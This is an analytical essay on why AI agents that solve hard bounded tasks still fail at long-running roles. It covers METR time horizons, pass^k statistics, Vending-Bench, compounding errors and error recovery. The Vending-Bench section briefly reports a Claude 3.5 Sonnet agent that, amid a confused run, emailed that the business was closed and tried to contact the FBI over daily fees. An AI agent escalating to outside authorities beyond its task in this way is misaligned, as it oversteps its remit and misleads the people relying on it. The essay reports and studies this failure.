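# Sustained competence versus peak ability in AI agents

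## Peak ability, sustained competence and how each is measured

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling a tool, reading the result and deciding what to do next. The best agents can complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Agents left in charge of something for months are much less dependable, even when each decision is easy. Researchers disagree about why, and about whether doing a hard thing once and doing ordinary things acceptably for a long time are two capabilities or one.

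Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024, showed high peak ability but unreliable sustained competence. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a study from the evaluation nonprofit METR, found that it could finish some software tasks that took human professionals more than four hours. At about the same time, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) put it in charge of a simulated vending machine, with $500 in cash, a $2 daily fee and the simple tasks of ordering stock, setting prices and collecting the takings. The longest runs in the experiment covered more than seven simulated months. Over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for a human player. But in its shortest run, after about 18 simulated days, it had treated goods as delivered before they arrived, failed to stock the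 machine, sent emails declaring the business closed, and tried to contact the FBI when it kept being charged the daily fee.

Models have since improved considerably. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks in METR's suite at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. Each of the 19 would take a person over eight hours. Running vending machines has remained harder for agents than one might expect. In *AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark in which agents run a network of machines and pay for every restocking visit, four of five agents did worse than a simple rule-based inventory program.

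### The terms

A scaffold is the program that runs the loop and supplies tools, notes and memory. In Vending-Bench, the scaffold showed the model the last 30,000 tokens (word fragments that models read and write) of its history at each turn, and gave it a scratchpad and two kinds of database for anything older. Models are always tested on work like this inside a scaffold, so a poor result can be caused by either. A step is one turn of the loop, in which the model reads its input, makes a call and gets a result.

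Coherence means keeping one's actions consistent with one's goal, earlier decisions and the actual situation over a long run. Agents can lose it through mistakes that have nothing to do with a hard problem. In the 18-day failure, the agent acted as if it had goods that were not there. It also believed that ten days without sales would end the business, when only ten days of unpaid fees would. Even in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's most profitable run, the agent ordered new products while usable stock sat in storage.

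A bounded task has a stated goal, an end point and a way to judge success. In one METR task, the goal is to make a trading simulator run 30 times faster while keeping all its functions. METR rates this at eight hours of human work. An open-ended role is continuing responsibility for an outcome, with no end point, and the holder must find the tasks that need doing. For example, a shopkeeper has to notice that sales are higher on weekends without being assigned to look for this.

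A task's length is separate from its openness, and adding up hours can be a misleading way to measure it. Under the rule in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide them up. Debugging a complex system can be a long task in METR's sense, because each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. Simulated businesses fall between a task and a role. They have a fixed end point and a score, but the agent decides what to do each day.

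### Two capabilities or one

Peak ability is the hardest piece of work an agent can do in a favourable attempt. Sustained competence is acceptable performance kept up over weeks or months of continuous responsibility. Peak ability is a maximum, so a single good run proves it and the bad runs do not count against it. Sustained competence is closer to a minimum, since one bad week can sink it. (Psychologists who study work draw a similar line between people's maximum and typical performance.)

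Under these definitions, a system can have one without the other. The inventory program in AutoVend has sustained competence at one narrow job but negligible peak ability. This is limited evidence, because someone who understood the job wrote the program's rules. Still, an agent that can do a day's engineering could presumably write such a program itself, so a lack of peak ability seems an unlikely reason for it to do worse than the program.

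A harder question is whether sustained competence follows from peak ability in language-model agents. Suppose researchers took several agents with equal scores on hard bounded tasks and gave them all the same long job in the same scaffold. If the agents also did equally well on the long job, and if whatever raised one score raised the other by a predictable amount, there would be no reason to distinguish two capabilities. If their results kept differing over months, or if better note-keeping improved performance on the long job but not on the hard tasks, the two capabilities would be distinct. A correlation between the two measures can't settle the question, because newer models are better at nearly everything. Peak scores and business profits would rise together across a few years of releases even if they had separate causes.

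### Repeated attempts: pass@k and pass^k

An agent may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, because language models generate text partly at random. The statistic pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed.

If an agent succeeds at a task 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, the probability that eight attempts all fail is 0.1⁸, so pass@8 is 1 − 0.1⁸, or nearly 100%. The probability that all eight succeed is 0.9⁸, so pass^8 is about 43%. The agent is therefore almost perfect for someone who can pick the best of eight results, but it fails more often than not for someone who needs all eight to be right.

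Researchers in code generation adopted pass@k because a programmer can run tests on ten candidate programs and keep the one that works. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed pass^k for work like customer service, where no one gets to throw away the bad attempts. To estimate it they run each task n times, count the c successes, and work out what share of all the possible groups of k runs contain only successes:

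pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Suppose an agent succeeds in three of four runs. The four runs make six possible pairs, and three of those pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 50%. Every pair contains at least one success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 100%.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task, has to be calculated for each task before averaging across tasks. The τ-bench results show how much this matters. GPT-4o, among the leading models of 2024, succeeded on about 61% of the retail tasks in a single attempt. Raising that average to the eighth power gives about 2%, but the measured pass^8 was about 25%. It was higher because the agent nearly always got some tasks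 right and nearly always got others wrong, and the tasks it could do reliably kept pass^8 up.

An agent that always solves half the tasks in a suite and never solves the other half has a pass@8 and a pass^8 of 50%. An agent with a 50% chance of solving each task on any attempt has a pass@8 of 99.6% and a pass^8 of 0.4%. Both score 50% on a single attempt, and *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) notes that published results often include only a single-attempt score. A manager could learn which tasks to give the first agent, but not the second, because the second is equally likely to fail at any of them.

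Real agents fall between these extremes, somewhat closer to the predictable one. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected from independent runs at the fitted success rates. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows more generally that when attempts share some hidden condition, pass^k is at least as high as the success rate raised to the power k, and usually higher. The two statistics still differ, though. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical work, the model GLM-5.3-Flash got at least one of three attempts right on 54% of one group of tasks, but all three right on only 31%.

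Of the two statistics, pass^k is closer to measuring sustained competence, but each attempt it counts starts the task afresh. In a role, an agent starts each day with whatever it left behind the day before, including any wrong entries in its notes. Its hazard rate (the chance of failing in the next short interval, given no failure so far) may therefore rise or fall as the run goes on, and repeating a task from the beginning cannot reveal that change.

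### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how well agents perform on hard tasks. It is the task length, measured in human expert time, at which a fitted curve gives an agent a set chance of success, usually 50% or 80%. It is the closest thing to a standard measure of peak ability, although it measures how often an agent succeeds on hard tasks rather than the best it has ever done.

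Kwa and colleagues based their measurement on how long tasks take people. They put together 170 tasks, ranging from picking out which of four files is a shell script (three seconds) to projects of eight hours and a few longer ones. They collected over 800 timed human attempts, mostly by professionals in software, machine learning and security. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If two people take two hours and eight hours, the length is four hours, whereas an ordinary average would be five. David Rein, a METR researcher, said in the podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP, 2026) that METR chose this mean because some people take far longer than others and it did not want the slowest to dominate. Researchers estimated the length of tasks that had no usable human time.

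Agents then try the same tasks, about eight times each in the original study, and a scoring program marks each run as a pass or a fail. Partial progress usually counts as a fail.

The last stage is the curve. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an 80% chance is odds of 4 to 1, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. METR's model assumes that the log-odds fall by a fixed amount every time the human time doubles:

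ln(p / (1 − p)) = s × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here t is the length of the task, p is the predicted chance of success, and s is the slope per doubling of task length. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and the odds are even, so p is 50% and h is the 50% horizon. METR estimates h and s for each agent from its passes and failures.

Take an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.7. An 80% chance needs log-odds of ln 4, or 1.39. Dividing by 0.7 gives 1.98, so the task must be almost exactly two doublings shorter than 16 hours. The 80% horizon is therefore about 4 hours. The whole curve looks like this:

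| Task length for a human expert | Log-odds of success | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 64 hours | −1.4 | 20% |
| 32 hours | −0.7 | 33% |
| 16 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 0.7 | 67% |
| 4 hours | 1.4 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 2.1 | 89% |
| 1 hour | 2.8 | 94% |

A gap of this size is normal. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons. Extending the imaginary agent's curve to 99% would give a horizon of about ten minutes, but that figure is unreliable. In a January note on the metric's limits, METR (2026) estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, with almost none of them faulty.

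Even the 80% horizon is somewhat suspect, because it comes from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizons after changing every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. Failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, and a flatter curve can cross the 50% line at a longer task length. An agent that occasionally fails trivial tasks may therefore get a longer 50% horizon, even though failures of that kind ruined the vending business.

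Critics have found other weaknesses in METR's horizon estimates. A forum post, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that the 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks of equal length differ so much in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, human time hardly predicts difficulty for AI, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the variation between people, would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate held steady in the same analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single model's horizon.

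An agent's time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not by how long the agent runs. The most common misreading is that an agent with a 16-hour horizon can work alone for 16 hours. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a 16-hour task in an afternoon, which would not show how it would behave on its second day. Tasks within the 50% horizon are also not necessarily safe to hand over, since METR wrote in its January note that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

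Vending-Bench, by contrast, is a long run of tiny tasks. The human player got through 67 simulated days in five hours, so METR's method of timing people might rate the whole run as a five-hour task. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the horizon of the newest models at about a working week, which is far longer, so the horizon alone would give no reason to expect them to struggle.

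Researchers have offered four main explanations for the trouble that long-running agents do have. The first is that staying coherent is a separate capability, which a model can lack even if it solves hard problems well. The second is that a small chance of error at each step compounds over thousands of steps, as in the earlier drop from 90% to 43%, so no missing capability is needed to explain the trouble. The third, which Cotra has explored, is that very long work is mostly shorter work joined together, in which case good records and handoffs between agents could supply the continuity that no single agent has. The fourth is that agents lack judgment and the ability to learn on the job, and that reliability on well-specified tasks would not make up for either.

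## The view that staying coherent is a capability of its own

People were discussing this idea before anyone had a good test of it. In May 2024, in the podcast episode *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, the host Dwarkesh Patel suggested that models might already be as smart as the smartest people at any given moment, but were less useful than they could be because five minutes later their code would no longer fit the project's broader goals. Schulman, who led the team that turns OpenAI's raw models into assistants, partly agreed. Most training data at the time covered single steps, and he expected training on whole projects to make models a lot better. But he also thought that models had other weaknesses, such as trouble thinking hard or paying attention to what people asked, and he did not expect a little more coherence to be enough for human-level AI.

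Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson built Vending-Bench around this idea. They founded Andon Labs, a company that tests agents by having them run businesses. In the February 2025 paper that introduced the benchmark, they asked why models that rivalled PhDs in many academic fields had not become "digital co-workers", and cited Schulman's guess that long-term coherence was the missing piece. METR had already found that models gained far less than people did from extra time on AI research problems. But those problems were very hard, so a model might have stalled because the research was beyond it. Backlund and Petersson instead made the job long and every part of it easy, so that they could measure coherence "in a more isolated manner".

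### The original Vending-Bench study

Backlund and Petersson tested nine models and planned five runs for each. A run could last up to 2,000 messages, and most used about 25 million tokens and took five to ten hours. A second model stood in for a human worker and did physical jobs, such as filling the machine, when the agent told it to. The human player had never seen the task and worked through a chat window with the same tools and instructions.

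| Player | Mean final net worth | Worst run | Day sales stopped (mean) | Day memory filled (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 67, the end of the run | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
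| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 111 |

Two models beat the person on average, but every model's worst run ended below the $500 it started with. Six of the nine models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, had a run in which they sold nothing. Comparing the worst of five runs with a person's only run is a little unfair to the models. The person thought bankruptcy would be very unlikely however many times they played, which is plausible but untested.

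The ranking also offers some evidence that coherence is separate from general ability. GPT-4o finished well below GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model. However, GPT-4o mini's higher average came from two good runs out of five, so chance could easily have produced that order.

The worst o3-mini run shows what a collapse looked like. The agent assumed that an order had arrived when it was still in transit, and went looking for someone who could resolve the problem. Later it began writing that it would use the tool for moving to the next day, without calling it. It made no working tool call in about the last 1,300 messages of the run. Calling a tool is about the easiest thing an agent does, and this one had been doing it since the start of the run.

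Backlund and Petersson concluded that growing input could not be the only cause of the breakdowns. The agent could see only its recent history, and models often do worse as their input gets longer, so memory could have contributed. To test this, they compared the day each model's memory filled up with the day it stopped selling. The correlation across the nine models was only 0.167, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its memory was full.

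That correlation depends almost entirely on Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose mean and worst results are identical, which would happen if its figures came from a single run. Without that model, the correlation among the other eight is about 0.81. Even this higher figure would not show that full memory causes collapse, because both quantities are counted in simulated days, and an agent that uses more messages per day will tend to reach both points sooner.

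A full memory can also do harm in two ways. Long input may confuse a model, in which case trouble should start while the input is growing. The oldest messages also drop out once the memory is full, so an agent that needs them will get into trouble after that point. The comparison bears mainly on confusion. Seven of the nine models stopped selling, on average, after their memory had filled, which fits forgetting quite well. The main evidence against forgetting is a side experiment with GPT-4o mini, in which agents with larger memories did worse than those with smaller ones.

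Backlund's recollection differs from the paper. In *Reality*, a 2026 Latent Space podcast interview, he said that almost the main lesson of the first Vending-Bench was that very full context windows (the text a model can take in at once) crashed the models, at a time when AI companies were not really training for long contexts. The original study is therefore much better evidence that agents collapsed on easy work than of why they collapsed.

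### The argument from easy steps

The case for a separate capability is that the same agent can do every step of a job in its good runs and still collapse in others. On this view, the ability to do each step can't be the whole explanation, so the agent must lack something it needs to link the steps together.

One weakness of this argument is that an agent can occasionally get even an easy step wrong. An agent that errs once in a thousand messages will make about two mistakes in a full run, and one of them may be a false belief about the state of the business. But human shopkeepers make mistakes too, and a late delivery rarely puts them out of business. So the argument depends less on how often an agent errs than on whether it can recover.

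Most of the collapses started the same way. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent told its helper to stock the goods. Sometimes the goods didn't arrive until later that day, so the helper reported an error. Backlund and Petersson point out that a person could have waited for the email confirming delivery, or checked the inventory again later. The agents instead went off on tangents, which differed from model to model.

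The first mistake in this sequence is poor evidence for a separate capability. Several models misread the same email in the same way, which looks more like a gap in their knowledge of how the simulation worked than a failure to keep track of the task. One more sentence in the instructions might have prevented it. What the agents did next is better evidence, because one simple check with a tool they already had would have corrected the mistake.

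But that check may no longer have been an easy step. A language model chooses its next action based on the text in its context, and after a mistake much of that text is its own. In the Latent Space interview, the co-host Vibhu suggested that repetition helped drive Claude 3.5 Sonnet's appeal to the FBI, because the model kept trying to quit and kept seeing that it was still being charged fees. An agent that can restock a machine in good runs, when its history makes sense, may be unable to do so after a hundred messages about fraud and ruin.

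A defender of the view can accept all this and define coherence as the ability to take easy steps correctly whatever history the agent has built up, and to notice when that history is wrong. I think this is the best version of the thesis, but it has a surprising consequence.

If coherence is the ability to act well given a messy history, a short test could measure it by starting an agent in the middle of a run that is going badly and recording what the agent does next.

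Andon Labs has since built a tool that could do this. Petersson said in a 2026 conference talk that the company can copy a real business and its agent's accumulated history at a chosen moment, then continue from there many times in simulation. The company used this method to measure how often different models would accept a harmful request, with 25 trials per model. The same method could start some copies just after the agent forms a false belief and others with that belief corrected. If the corrected copies did well and the rest collapsed, the history would be the cause of the collapse.

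Some of the decline in Vending-Bench involved no obvious mistake. The o3-mini agent went through long stretches of waiting for the next day, without restocking or writing to suppliers. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee for GPT-4o mini, it sold no more than before and seemed to get stuck in loops of waiting. Waiting a day is often right, so no single step looks like an error, but a month of waiting ruins a shop. This waiting is harder to explain by occasional slips than the delivery failures are, and it is probably the study's best evidence that the agents lacked something other than the ability to get single steps right.

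The agents of early 2025 could sometimes recover from a collapse, but not reliably. In one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash declared that its business had failed and stopped doing anything useful. More than 800 messages later, it reread an old email, inferred from the date that its goods had arrived, and went back to selling.

### Andon Labs' later judgment

Andon Labs changed its assessment a year later. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Andon Labs wrote that most AIs had been terrible at long-term coherence when it created the benchmark, but "the best models don't struggle with this anymore." thezvi quotes the thread at length in *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly*. Opus 4.6 had just averaged $8,017 on Vending-Bench 2, a harder version of the benchmark that lasts a full simulated year. The previous record was $5,478. Andon Labs attributed the model's lead to negotiating,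 setting prices and building a good network of suppliers. In the Latent Space interview, Backlund likewise said that the early models "crashed out earlier", whereas current ones get through the whole year every time.

The agents' use of notes changed too. In the original study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote long daily summaries on its scratchpad and never reread them. Opus 4.6 was the first model Andon Labs had seen go back to its own notes to check which suppliers were good.

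This history rules out the strongest form of the thesis, that coherence would remain a barrier even as models improved. It is consistent with a weaker form, that coherence is a distinct capability that models can acquire. In the same way, a gifted mathematician who learns to answer letters on time has acquired a second skill, separate from mathematics.

Schulman predicted in 2024 that practice on long projects would help models stay coherent, and Petersson said in a 2026 talk that AI companies had since trained their models heavily on long coding tasks. Vending-Bench now serves mainly to test whether that training carries over to unfamiliar work such as running a business. If it does, coherence can transfer between fields, and the early models lacked it partly because they had too little practice. But the models also became better at individual steps over the same period, so their improvement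 alone can't establish whether coherence is a separate capability or a result of better individual steps.

A setback in May 2026 comes closer to separating them. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. It often left its vending machine mostly empty, rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run, and kept a dozen overlapping notes, including one called "biz_state" and another called "BUSINESS_STATE". The result surprised the company, so it reran the model set to reason less before acting. Opus 4.8 then did much better, but still worse than Opus 4.7.

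Andon Labs suspects that the extra reasoning filled the context window. When that happens, the scaffold compacts the history into a shorter version, which can lose details. At the highest setting, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens and went through more than twice as many compactions. More reasoning usually helps a model with a hard problem, so a setting that should have raised peak ability seems to have lowered performance on the long job.

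Petersson later offered another explanation for the setback: Anthropic had removed a part of the training meant to develop business skills. That could explain why Opus 4.8 trailed Opus 4.7 even at the lower setting, but not the difference between the two settings, because the model and its training were the same in both. Andon Labs has not shown that compaction was responsible. If it was, an agent's coherence depends on how its scaffold handles memory as well as on the model, and a newer model can be less coherent than an older one.

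## The view that long work fails because small errors compound

A simpler explanation is that an agent has some chance of getting each step wrong, and a longer job has more steps. If an agent makes a fatal error once in a thousand messages on average, it will survive a 2,000-message Vending-Bench run only about 14% of the time, even though almost every message it sends is fine. On this view, long jobs require reliability at each step rather than a separate capability for sustained work.

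The AI researcher Yann LeCun made a version of this argument about tokens in 2023. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) illustrates it with a model that gets 1% of its tokens wrong. Such a model would produce a fully correct 100-token passage only about 37% of the time, and the odds would fall quickly for longer passages. Models now write long programs that work, so the argument must be wrong somewhere, at least for tokens. The paper argues that models often correct themselves as they write, and that errors concentrate in a small number of key tokens. If a thousand-token answer had ten key tokens, each 99% reliable, and no errors elsewhere, it would be right about 90% of the time. For agents too, the number of messages may be a poor measure of how many chances there are to fail.

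### From error rates to half-lives

Suppose a job has n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the job. The chance of success is p multiplied by itself n times, or pⁿ. To find the longest job the agent can do at a success rate s, set pⁿ equal to s and take logarithms:

n = ln s / ln p

An agent that is 99% reliable per step has a 50% horizon of 69 steps. At 99.9% reliability, the horizon is 693 steps, and at 99.99% it is about 6,900. Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten makes the horizon about ten times longer.

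Real work doesn't come in equal steps, so the model also has a continuous form. Let λ be the hazard rate, measured here per hour of work, and assume that it never changes. Divide a job of t hours into n short intervals. The chance of surviving each one is about 1 − λt/n, so the chance of surviving them all is (1 − λt/n)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches

S(t) = e^(−λt)

This is the curve of radioactive decay, and it has a half-life of ln 2 / λ. The horizon at any success rate s is the half-life multiplied by ln s / ln 0.5. For an agent with a half-life of 16 hours:

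| Success rate needed | Share of the half-life | Longest job |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 16 hours |
| 80% | about 1/3 | 5 hours 9 minutes |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 2 hours 26 minutes |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 14 minutes |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 83 seconds |

The kind of curve METR uses gave the hypothetical 16-hour agent described earlier a time horizon of about 4 hours at 80% success and 10 minutes at 99%, so the two models give fairly similar results over this range.

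If the hazard is constant, an agent's chance of failing in the next hour doesn't depend on how long it has already worked. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through the first 16 hours of a job has the same chance of getting through the next 16 if it reaches them. Doubling the length of a job therefore squares the chance of success, so this agent's chance of completing a 32-hour job is 25%.

### Ord's half-life

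In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, tried this model on the results that Kwa and colleagues had collected from their 170 tasks. He compared exponential curves with METR's own curves for the success rates of six agents. The exponential fitted better for some agents and worse for others, and about equally well overall. Ord preferred it because it has one parameter instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, it predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, compared with the 15 minutes that Kwa and colleagues had estimated.

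Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks in sequence, and that failing any one of them means failing the whole task. Ord also thought it suggested that the agents of the time were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. But Ord did not formally compare the two curves, called the results "merely suggestive", and said that nobody knew whether the model would hold for other kinds of task. There is a little evidence that it does. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies the same curve to a set of mathematical programming problems and reports that real AI models come fairly close to it, even though such problems often depend on one insight rather than a long chain of steps.

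The people in METR's data did better on long tasks than a constant hazard rate predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply about 6% at 12 hours, but their success rate at that length was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks. The human curve may also pool people of different ability, which would make success appear to decline more slowly than it does for any one person. Pooling tasks of different difficulty could do the same to an agent's curve. In February 2026 Ord accepted a new analysis in which agents' hazard rates fall as a task goes on, although Zhao argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that a curve drawn across different tasks cannot establish this.

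Success rates can also fall exponentially with task length when an agent makes no random slips. Suppose that 2% of subtasks are beyond an agent and that it does all the others perfectly. About half of all tasks with 34 subtasks will include an impossible one, and longer tasks will include one more often. The agent has a half-life of 34 subtasks, but retrying a failed task will never help because the agent will fail at the same subtask each time.

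Repeated attempts can distinguish missing abilities from slips, because only an agent that lacks an ability will keep failing at the same tasks. In METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found considerably more agreement between repeated runs than independent slips would produce. Missing abilities therefore probably explain a good part of Ord's curve. That makes the curve a weaker guide to how an agent would do at running a shop, which requires the same few abilities every week. If an agent has all of them, its risk of failure would grow over time only if it also slips.

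### Small gains in accuracy, large gains in length

The arithmetic that made LeCun pessimistic can also be a reason for optimism. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that improvements compound too. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point on a test of single steps, but it multiplies the horizon by ten. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) uses this relation to explain the growth of METR's horizons. Error rates tend to fall as a power of training compute, which has grown exponentially. Since the horizon is roughly inversely proportional to the error rate, it grows exponentially as well.

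Sinha and colleagues then measured how long models could keep executing a simple plan. They wanted a task that required no planning or outside knowledge, so they gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best in this test, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made a mistake within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to reach that point. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, including smaller ones that were almost perfect on the first turn.

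These models had to answer directly, and letting models reason first made a much bigger difference. In another test, the researchers gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list that each could add up with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could handle no more than six words. Claude 4 Sonnet, with reasoning, reached 432, and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If every addition had the same independent chance of error, the last two results would imply step accuracies of about 99.95% and 99.99%. A test of single additions would barely detect that difference, even though GPT-5 could handle a list five times as long.

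The difficulty of each step also matters. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), Qwen3 models from the same range of sizes kept a written counter that went up by one each turn. They kept the counter correctly where they had failed to keep the running total. That fits the compounding view well, since adding one is easier than looking up a number and adding two digits.

### Errors that lead to more errors

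In the running-total experiment, the accuracy of individual turns also fell as the run went on, even though every turn was equally difficult. This result is harder to reconcile with simple compounding. The two possible causes were the growing length of the input and the models' reactions to their own earlier mistakes.

To separate these, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's past answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the largest models were still nearly perfect, so length alone barely reduced their accuracy. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate they became. The researchers call this self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from training models to produce likely continuations of a text, because after a string of wrong sums another wrong sum is likely. Larger models were no less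 susceptible, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Self-conditioning does not change the chance of a perfect run, because it can only begin after the first mistake. But most jobs can survive a mistake, and in those it matters a great deal. The agent's error rate is low while things are going well and higher after something has gone wrong, so one cannot predict its success over n steps by measuring its success rate per step on fresh tasks and raising that to the power n.

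Agents' errors still come in clusters, even though most agents now reason before they act. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs. In the software and computer-use tasks, each step was labelled right or wrong. In software tasks, 3.0% of the steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that followed a wrong one. In computer-use tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of this clustering may come from hard stretches of a task, where an agent would make several mistakes whatever its history. Sinha and colleagues' experiment avoids that difficulty because they chose the errors themselves.

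If the software figures stayed fixed throughout a long run, about 4.8% of all steps would be wrong. Independent errors at that rate would leave 25% of 28-step runs free of mistakes. With the errors clustered, about 43% of runs would be free of mistakes, and the remaining runs would contain more mistakes each. Applying pⁿ to the average error rate would therefore predict too few perfect runs and too few mistakes in the others.

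Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, compared pⁿ with what agents achieved. They had 19 models do small jobs with simulated web services, such as renewing an expired login and fetching a reading, first singly and then in chains of up to 20. If each job's outcome were independent of the others, the success rates on single jobs would imply that the models complete 41.4% of the 20-job chains. They completed 74.4%, excluding two groups of chains that included some no model could pass. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which checks only the last job and those earlier ones classed as essential. Successful runs typically used 14 calls for a chain of 20 jobs, so agents presumably skipped some. Wan and colleagues also think that a model that copes with the start of a chain tends to cope with the rest.

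*Beyond pass@1* (2026) emphasises cases in which success fell faster than it would if errors were independent. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, which would imply 33% on tasks four times as long, but it managed only 22.2%. Average success across all ten models, however, fell more slowly than independent errors would imply. It went from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, where the same rule would give about 34%, and it fell no further on the longest tasks.

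### How recovery changes the arithmetic

The main objection to pⁿ is that agents notice and repair some of their mistakes. Suppose an agent makes an error at each step with probability q and repairs a share r of its errors, while each unrepaired error ruins the job. The chance of a fatal error at each step is then q(1 − r), and the chance of completing n steps is

(1 − q(1 − r))ⁿ

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, offer some realistic values for r. They examined 1,403 errors in agent runs and found that agents repaired 54.8% of them in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks without outside help, typically within two or three steps. With an error rate of 1% per step, chosen for illustration, the results are:

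| Share of errors repaired | Success over 100 steps | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 69 steps |
| 32.8% (web tasks) | 51% | 103 steps |
| 54.8% (desktop tasks) | 64% | 153 steps |
| 90% | 90% | 693 steps |

Repairing nine in ten errors helps as much as making a tenth as many. The calculation overstates the benefit of repairs in one respect, because it treats a repaired error as if it had never happened. Among the runs with errors that Duan and colleagues studied, agents completed the task 60.0% of the time when they had repaired every error and 20.6% when they had repaired none. When they had repaired only some, they completed it 18.0% of the time, no better than with no repairs, which fits the assumption that one unrepaired error is often enough to ruin a job.

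In practice, an error may also linger before it does serious damage. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) models this with three states: clean, contaminated and failed. In its example, at each step a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. With no recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance of returning to clean at each step, about 60% survive. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a modest ability to repair errors can matter more than making modestly fewer of them.

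A defender of the compounding view can accept all this and count only unrepaired errors. If the repair rate stays constant, the chance of avoiding such an error still falls exponentially as the task gets longer, so the agent still has a half-life. But reliability now depends on both avoiding mistakes and recovering from them. Recovery is very close to the best version of coherence, an agent's ability to take easy steps correctly after its own earlier steps have gone wrong. The two views then differ mainly over whether recovery improves along with accuracy at single steps.

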